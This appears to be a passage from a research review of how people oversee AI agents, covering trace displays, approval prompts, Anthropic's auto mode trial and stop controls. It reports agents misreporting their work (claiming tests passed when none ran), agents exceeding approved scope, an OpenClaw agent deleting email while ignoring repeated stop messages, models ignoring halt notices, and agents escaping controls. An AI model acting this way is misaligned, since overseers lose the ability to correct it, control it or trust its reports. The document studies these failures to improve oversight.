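M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is their pooled standard deviation. The last factor corrects for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate the effect, and df is the total number of results minus two. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they averaged 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old one, and s was about 61.7 seconds. The difference is −41.2 seconds, or −0.67 standard deviations, which the correction brings to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

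| Outcome | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy appears to come entirely from fewer false alarms. The published percentages and average ratings imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with either display, but wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old one and none with the new. People who missed errors were also more confident with the new display that nothing was wrong, which in ordinary work would presumably make them less likely to take a second look. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this confidence.

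Small studies like this one, with 12 participants, are useful for discovering how people go wrong but poor at measuring how much a design helps. The confidence intervals give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, that range runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit, so the study can't rule out that the new display helps quite a lot. The interval for time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The last two comparisons are weaker still, because they use only 11 to 13 judgements on each side, some of them from the same person, and the people who caught an error with one display may differ from those who caught one with the other.

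The set-up probably matters too. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would narrow any gap between the displays. The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, whereas software that generated them would make mistakes of its own.

### Other displays, similar results

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a tool that uses a language model to pick out the web pages an agent relied on. It reopens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and searches in place and the key details highlighted. If the agent searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

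In a test with 14 people, the time needed to reach a correct answer fell from 168 to 130 seconds. Accuracy rose from 75 to 82 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference, and from 61 to 68 per cent for wrong answers alone. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants used the pages to check the answer independently, but others only checked that the agent had done what they expected. These results look similar to those of the Magentic-UI experiment, and they came from a different team with a different design.

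HANSEL also made the work slightly more accessible. One participant whose first language wasn't English said the highlights saved the effort of translating long passages. But the red highlights were hard to see on Reddit's largely red pages.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain in accuracy from separating a trace into an activity feed, a timeline and other views. Eight people took 90 seconds on average to answer questions about what an agent had done, down from 145, and their accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent. But they only had to look up facts, such as which files the agent had produced, and didn't have to judge whether the work was good. Finding facts faster should help people judge the work, but the other two experiments suggest that it doesn't help automatically.

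Programmers can also inspect a diff, a comparison of files before and after a change. It shows effects directly, without relying on the agent's account of them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing it all as one diff so the reviewer can judge related changes together. For diffs too large to review line by line, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that ranks the regions most worth a reviewer's time.

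In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew an agent's changes as a map of the program, marking which parts the agent had added, modified or removed. If someone asks for a confirmation email and the map shows changes to the payment module, those changes are worth checking even if everything still works. Twelve developers used the tool on their own projects for a week and found that it helped them see whether changes had stayed within scope. The study didn't measure how many errors they caught. Such a map seems best suited to revealing changes in the wrong place. It would help less with a silent defect inside the right module, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that agents often present flawed work as complete and plausible.

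### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

All these displays depend to some extent on the agent's own account of its work, which is a serious weakness. A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces other text, and the explanation need not match what led to the action. For example, the agent may write that it chose the cheapest suitable product when it never applied the price filter. In that case, presenting its reasons more clearly only makes a false account easier to believe.

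Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested part of this by comparing each agent's plan and final report with the log, which the surrounding software writes, not the agent. When an agent followed its plan, its report resembled what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan. The measure is crude, since it sorts all actions into six types and a typical report has only four claims. Still, the result suggests that reports are least informative about the process when the work doesn't go as planned.

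One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the log contained no test run, only text searches through the test files. In another, the agent announced a new pull request (a proposed code change) when it had only read existing material. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the logs for 36. The 99 came from claims that simple matching couldn't settle, so the share of all claims with support is probably higher.

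A display can't reveal an agent's true motives, but it can reduce how much the overseer needs to know them. It would naturally show effects first, such as the files that changed, the items in the cart, or the messages sent. Evidence for the result would come next, taken from the log or the original web page. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. "All tests pass" would carry a visible warning if no action had verified it. The agent's stated reasons would come last, after the overseer has had a chance to form a view.

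This ordering is a sensible inference from the evidence, but none of these experiments tested it directly. The system can also make mistakes when choosing which evidence to show. HANSEL's language model missed 14 per cent of the relevant pages and sometimes mistook its own reasoning for page content. A mismatch between plan and log is not always a bad sign, either. Agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps, and those that departed further from their plans were no more likely to need correction later. A display that flagged every departure would therefore produce many false alarms.

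The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping easily accessible, because they sometimes contain the only clue to a problem. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, an agent asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum wrote "Answering using domain knowledge" in its reasoning, which meant that it had not looked the answer up. In the aquarium task, too, the line in which the agent mentions an estimate may be the quickest way to discover that it guessed the ticket price.

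## Approval prompts and why people click through them

Approval prompts give overseers a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm, but people approve nearly everything. In the largest experiment so far, they let through 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they were shown. People did much better in smaller studies, where the sessions were short and dangerous requests were common. This suggests that the problem is at least partly how often prompts appear and what they show.

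### From a request to a standing rule

Suppose the office manager's agent tries to delete an invoice. The agent writes a command, and the software around it holds the command while checking its settings. If no rule covers the command, the run pauses and a prompt appears. "Allow" runs the command. "Refuse" sends the refusal back to the agent, which usually looks for another way to do the job. A third button, often labeled "don't ask again", creates a standing rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a version of this in Claude Code's Manual mode, which prompts the user before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

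A refusal can block less than the person intended. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A single refuse button doesn't let a person specify whether they mean "don't delete this file" or "don't remove any duplicates."

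An approval can also permit more than the person intended. Someone who allows every Python command has allowed almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) replayed 50 real work sessions and marked 291 points where an agent went beyond what its user had approved. Ordinary "always allow" rules would have stopped none of them. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder later deleted another project's folder. In the paper's user study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

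### Anthropic's trial

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in auto mode, in which an AI model called a model reviewer checks the agent's actions before they run and allows or blocks them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the experiment the company used to justify the change.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

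Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6 per cent. The model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

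An approval rate of 97 per cent proves little on its own, because most requests are harmless and an ideal reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is more worrying when compared with the trial, where testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused a clearly dangerous command only about 5 per cent of the time. That is hardly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind. Although the two groups are different people, the content of the prompt seems to have almost stopped affecting the answer.

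### What a person adds as a second gate

Anthropic reports that a model reviewer blocked 800 commands that human testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked only 6 more commands than using the reviewer alone.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
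| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the reviewer or the person can block a command, together they catch 937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 per cent. The person has to answer every prompt the reviewer lets through to add 0.6 percentage points.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, where they could have helped. They blocked 6 of these 116 commands (5 per cent), compared with 137 of the 937 that the reviewer caught (15 per cent). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Perhaps both missed some commands because they looked harmless.

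The calculation probably undervalues an attentive person working on their own files, who knows what they asked for. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user, for example, had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The user would know whether they meant that, but a tester judging an obviously dangerous command in a made-up project has no such advantage. Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and it still recommends that people review major changes to live systems themselves.

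### How far to trust the trial

With 1,053 testers, chance could move the human catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a greater source of doubt. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, and approving a command that would wipe a disposable test machine is not necessarily a misjudgement. But they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch. People protecting their own work would probably do better than 13.6 per cent, but the stakes would need to have a very large effect to close a gap of 75 points.

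The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report a false-alarm rate for the testers. It also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was changing its default to a feature that it says is associated with about 25 per cent more proposed code changes per user among business customers.

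Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

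These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode has more serious harm across all sessions. If, to use invented numbers, the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions per 1,000 and 0.72 auto mode sessions per 1,000. Auto mode would then have the higher rate instead of manual approval. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The figures do show that manual approval failed to prevent some serious harm.

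Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour. He noted that the reviewer still missed 11 per cent of the commands, but he was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any reviewer could stop an agent from following plausible setup instructions that install a malicious package. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

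The 89 per cent also depends on what counts as dangerous. When *Options, Not Clicks* replayed its 50 sessions through an earlier version of auto mode, the reviewer stopped 6 of the 291 actions that went beyond the user's approval. The paper acknowledges that auto mode looks for actions that are risky in themselves, and that many of the 291 may have been harmless. A user who wants to keep the AI within a folder still needs a different safeguard.

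Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

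There were only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third concerned actions nobody had requested. Some of the remaining approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action themselves let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have been glad of the help.

### Why people stop reading

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval prompts. At least four things contribute to this decline, though the name suggests only tiredness.

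People respond less and less to a signal that keeps repeating without consequences, which is called habituation. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* worried about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the paper's survey, a third said they had become less careful over time, although nearly half still believed they read requests carefully.

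Knowing about the dangers of agents doesn't seem to stop people from approving actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61 per cent, compared with 67 per cent of the others).

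**Rare targets.** In visual search tasks, such as checking X-ray images of bags for weapons, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. Even a well-rested person would be affected, so breaks alone would not solve the problem.

If the effect seen with X-ray images also applies to approval prompts, it would help explain why results differ so much between studies. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a whole session and blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half the requests were unsafe, and people blocked 45 per cent of the unsafe ones even with an ordinary prompt. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that this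 effect explains the gap. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying how often violations appear, which would test the effect directly.

**Unreadable commands.** Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a short command can be hard to assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran without a prompt because users had set everything to be approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. Reading a prompt slowly doesn't help people who can't understand it, and some screen-reader users can't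 reach the prompt at all.

Anthropic estimates that approval prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day and spends 33 seconds on each, the median time for the most effective prompt in Hossain and colleagues' trial, would spend 55 minutes a day on them. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), that person would spend about 92 hours reading prompts for each dangerous command that appeared. That time would be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a company's database, but not if it would only have deleted a scratch file. Clicking through any one prompt is therefore not obviously irrational, although it leaves the person unprotected when a dangerous command does appear.

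The interruptions also defeat the purpose of using an agent. As one developer put it in *Let the Agent Do It?*, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual requests, but they are evidently willing to say no, because they reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown.

The user sees a plan once, before the work starts, so reading it causes little interruption. The plan is in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. Wu and colleagues found that developers mostly step in when an agent departs from what they want. About 65 per cent had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34 per cent had intervened because it was about to run a risky or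 destructive command.

The two rejection rates don't measure the same thing, however. People often reject a plan only to change one step, and plans probably need changing far more often than single commands need blocking. A high rejection rate also doesn't show that people find the right faults. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most participants who could not edit a flawed plan trusted it anyway. People would probably approve a plan to "remove duplicate invoices", because the mistake only becomes visible when the agent picks a particular file. Reviewing a plan is a good way to settle the scope of the work, but dangerous details still need a separate check.

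### Asking less often

Software can reduce the number of prompts by confining an agent to an isolated workspace, applying rules the user has set, or having a model review actions first. All three methods save time, but there is only weak evidence that they make people better at judging the remaining prompts.

In Yan's experiment, one group used a model that let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 cases of overreach. Although most of their prompts should have been refused, these people blocked only 53.9 per cent of the overreach, no better than the group that answered all 18 prompts. The session may have been too short for fatigue to set in, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full working day.

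Another group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's data can't show this. Yan also recruited some of this group later and did not assign them at random.

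Narrower rules seem more promising. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* offers several scopes for a permission, such as one file or one folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond the chosen scope. In a test with 16 people, it handled 41.9 per cent of actions without a new prompt. People chose a lasting permission for 46 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13 per cent under the usual all-or-nothing version. In a replay of real sessions, the system flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went too far by its designers' definition. The 16-person test did not establish whether people judged the remaining prompts well.

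Designers could also sort actions by whether they are reversible. The office manager's agent could rename 400 invoices without asking, then show the changes in a single list with an undo button, while a permanent deletion would get its own prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult. Auto mode already applies part of this idea by letting agents edit files inside a project freely, because version control keeps the old copies. None of these studies tested whether such sorting raises the catch rate. It would at least concentrate the prompts on actions where a missed error does the most harm, provided that the software can distinguish reversible actions, such as moving a file to another folder, from irreversible ones, such as emailing it to the wrong supplier.

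### Asking better

The best evidence for a redesigned prompt comes from Hossain and colleagues. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks innocent, so the user can't tell from the request that the file was built from the raw rows.

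The researchers compared four prompts. The first briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them, stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Each of 80 volunteers used one prompt for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The last column below is calculated from the pooled results.

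| Prompt | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| Instruction and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| Same facts with the effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s | 1.8 |

People became somewhat more suspicious with each step, but the rise in d′ indicates that they also got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Most of the gain came from supplying the missing information. Stating the effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference from the full log could be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

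An approval prompt also has to describe a command's effect correctly. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to detect violations raised an alert in 107 of 120 test cases, missed seven and returned "unknown" in six. If a prompt states the wrong effect as fact, people may trust it more than the raw command they could not read. The researchers therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it and show any gaps in the record.

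Employers could also plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, among the real requests. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's trial shows that planted errors can measure how well people review, since they revealed that testers missed 86 per cent. Whether they also improve reviewing is untested. They might counteract the low-prevalence effect. For someone who gets 100 prompts a day and would otherwise see one dangerous-looking request in 100 days, one planted command a day would make such requests a hundred times more common. But planted errors add interruptions, and people may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that records of how people review are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

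The crudest remedy is to force a delay. The allow button might stay inactive for five seconds, or the person might have to type a file's name before deleting it. Mitchell and colleagues propose such friction for consequential actions but don't test it on approval prompts. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that extra time alone is not enough, since people took longer with the full log than with the stated effect but caught no more problems. A delay on every prompt would also give people another reason to switch prompts off. Delays make the most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo, when the prompt gives the person something useful to read while they wait.

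## Stop, pause, override and undo controls

If an approval prompt fails to catch a harmful action, or the user has switched prompts off, the overseer can still interrupt the agent or repair the damage. They might need to stop the agent, pause it, override its decisions or undo its actions. Most people would look for a stop button, but a system that stops an agent well may be unable to do the other three.

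Suppose the office manager sees that the agent has deleted an invoice it mistook for a duplicate. The manager could stop the run permanently, pause it to look through the folder, or override the agent's rule for recognising duplicates and let it continue with a better one. Whichever they choose, they would also need an undo control to restore the invoice.

| Control | What it does | What the system underneath needs |
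|---|---|---|
| Halt | Ends the run | A program outside the model that can end the agent's process and everything the agent has started |
| Pause | Holds the run but keeps its place | A saved copy of the task and the results so far, and a safe point between two actions |
| Override | Puts the overseer's decision in place of the agent's | A decision that has not yet taken effect, and a lasting record of the replacement |
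| Undo | Restores what the agent changed | A copy of the earlier state, or an action that reverses the effect |

Stopping the agent partway may leave the folder worse off than finishing or never starting. For example, 200 of the 400 invoices might be renamed while the spreadsheet still lists the old names. Pausing preserves the work, and a blind user may need a pause wherever the agent faces a choice. But if the manager moves files during the pause, the agent will resume with outdated information about the folder.

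### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety specialist and director of alignment at Meta, found that she couldn't stop her own AI agent. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. Hers ran on a Mac mini. She had tried it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble and "got overconfident", she wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

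Yue then gave the agent access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the older part of a conversation because a model can read only a limited amount at once. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

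The agent started deleting mail. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked it from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, which ended the deletions. The agent later produced an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again, but another compaction could remove that promise, just as the first had removed her instruction.

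It isn't clear how much mail Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails and IBTimes UK reports thousands, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails. A comment in one of the commands mentions the trash, so she may have been able to recover some messages.

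OpenClaw had a stop control at the time. It ended a run if the user sent "/stop" or a message consisting only of one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The six words appear in the code that OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* replaced. None of Yue's messages matched, so the software probably passed them to the model as ordinary chat. This is an inference from the code rather than from a log of the incident, but if it is right, "stop" alone would have worked where "Stop don't do anything" failed.

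The developers soon added longer phrases. Their first version deliberately left out "do not do that", which could easily be an ordinary correction, but the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) include it as a stop command. All three of Yue's phrases now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, which includes "halt" but no longer includes "wait". A longer list will catch more messages, but no list can cover everything a frightened person might type. A visible button would be more reliable because nobody would have to guess which words work.

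### Asking the model to stop

An agent works in a loop. The software sends the conversation to the model, the model replies with an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. A typed message is also added to the conversation, so the model can't read it until its next turn, and may then give more weight to the unfinished task. By default, OpenClaw uses such a message to "guide the active run at the next model boundary". A true stop control ends the loop itself, however the model would have responded.

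*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models that reason at length before answering. A hard interrupt inserts a marker that forces the model to end its reasoning, while a soft interrupt, such as "Please answer faster", leaves it free to continue.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how agents respond to a request to halt. The agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and running programs. After the first or second command, they received a notice that the operation had been halted and that they should issue no more commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

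Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 runs and issued about two and a half more commands on average. When the notice came with a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it came as a message, they finished the task anyway and mentioned the notice in all 20 final reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80 per cent of the time in the same setup. Munirathinam then had the surrounding software end the loop whenever the notice appeared, which stopped the agent in all 120 runs across six models. On the same task, agents that were only asked to stop did so 23 per cent of the time.

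The variation between models is reason enough not to rely on a request to stop in an emergency, though newer models may well comply more often, and little about a harmless health check makes a halt urgent. The enforced stop's perfect score is unsurprising, because software can easily end a loop when a fixed marker appears.

Messages are better suited to overriding a decision, because the overseer has to explain what should happen instead, but the agent may not adapt. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave agents 165 web tasks and sent a necessary change of instructions about 60 per cent of the way through. When the change added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55 per cent of the amended tasks, and the weakest completed 23 per cent. Successes mostly came within about ten actions of the message, so an agent that hasn't adapted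 by then probably won't.

Some of these failures would have happened without any interruption, since the tasks were difficult. The messages helped, because Opus met the final requirements in only 13 per cent of tasks without them. But the changes in this test never made earlier work invalid. An overseer who corrects the rule for duplicates after 14 deletions needs the agent to follow the new rule and repair what it did under the old one.

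### What machine safety has settled

Engineers settled many of these questions for factory machinery long ago. The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without disabling other protections such as fire suppression. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard also forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. According to the industrial supplier Leuze, the control is red on a yellow background so that people can recognise it without thinking.

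A second standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes to a controlled stop, then cuts it. Category 2 is also a controlled stop but leaves the power on afterwards. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

For an agent, a category 0 stop would kill the process at once, even in the middle of writing a file. A category 1 stop would let it finish the file, then end the process and cancel its passwords. A pause resembles category 2, because the agent can still act. By this analogy, a pause button shouldn't be the only emergency control.

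Most of the ISO principles suit agents well. The standard expects a single action to stop a machine, but Yue needed several messages, a run through the house and a command on another machine. The rule that a machine must stay stopped is also useful, because agent software often restarts itself. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, subagents (helpers started by the main agent) stay stopped if someone explicitly stopped them, but can resume if they were only interrupted by a restart of the program that runs them. Someone who restarts that program in a panic could therefore find the subagents running again.

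The principle that carries over least well is that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. This is reasonable for a metal press, which is nearly always safer when still, but an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. European law requires that overseers be able to halt high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but the developer has to create such a state first. An agent could work on a copy of the records and replace the original only when the copy is complete, so that halting it at any moment would leave the original intact.

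### What a stop doesn't reach

Cutting power to a press stops the whole machine, but an agent's work may be spread over several programs and computers, some belonging to other people. *Panic Stop*, part of the documentation for a small agent project called GoClaw, lists network requests already in transit as a limitation of its typed stop. If the office manager's agent has sent a payment instruction to the bank, stopping the agent won't cancel the payment.

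According to OpenClaw's documentation, what a stop command ends depends on how someone gives it. Typing "/stop" in the main chat ends the current work, clears the waiting messages and cancels the helpers, along with any helpers they have started. If a program sends the ordinary abort command without naming a particular run, the helpers keep running. Neither method ends commands that the agent has deliberately started in the background. The documented way to end those is to ask the agent, which again depends on the model's cooperation.

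If OpenClaw fails to stop every helper, it reports an error with the number it stopped and the number it failed to stop. This is worth copying, because a screen that shows "Stopped" while two helpers are still running is worse than one with no stop button, since the overseer will probably walk away.

Another approach is to cut off the agent's access. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The agent's process may still be running, but it can no longer open the mailbox or the customer database. This also works on helpers that nobody can locate, provided they use the same credentials and the mailbox or database checks those credentials on each request. It doesn't affect copies of data the agent has already downloaded.

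### How much damage happens before a stop takes effect

Even a perfect stop control works only after someone has used it. If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the damage is that rate multiplied by the total delay:

harm = action rate × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time to halt)

Suppose the office manager's agent wrongly deletes one invoice every two seconds. Each of the four overseers takes 55 seconds to notice, and the system takes 5 seconds to halt after receiving the command. The overseers differ only in how long they need to reach the control. All the numbers are illustrative.

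| Overseer (illustrative) | Time to reach the control | Total delay | Invoices deleted, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the computer, with a stop key | 2 s | 62 s | 31 |
| At the computer, with limited hand function, using one switch to step through the buttons on the screen | 40 s | 100 s | 50 |
| In another room, with a phone that can't stop the agent | 120 s | 180 s | 90 |
| Without the right password, having to find an administrator | 900 s | 960 s | 400 |

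The second overseer notices the problem as quickly as the first but loses 19 more invoices. Being able to assign a second switch to the stop command would eliminate that difference. The third overseer needs a stop control on the phone, and the fourth needs permission to use one. If an alert helped them notice the problem in 15 seconds, the first three overseers would each lose 20 fewer invoices, but the fourth would still lose the whole folder.

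Limiting the agent's speed helps all four overseers. At one deletion every ten seconds, they would lose about 6, 10, 18 and 96 invoices. The same limit would be a nuisance for harmless actions such as reading files, so it should probably apply only to actions that are hard to reverse.

The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually. But one command can delete an entire folder, or one email can reveal a secret, before the overseer notices anything. A silent defect may go unnoticed for weeks. A stop control is of little use in either case, so the overseer has to rely on preventing the harm or undoing it.

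Large organisations can also be slow to stop an agent. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its response system after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This default is sensible because staff who are still undecided must stop the agent. But an agent that took one action every two seconds could take 900 more in that half hour. OpenAI says it wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

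### What driving studies show about taking over

Sometimes the overseer has to stop the agent and take over its task. ChatGPT's agent, for example, lets users take control of its browser and finish a step. Researchers have extensively studied the same kind of handover in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average time from an alert or hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time available, presumably because they used it to look around and settle into position.

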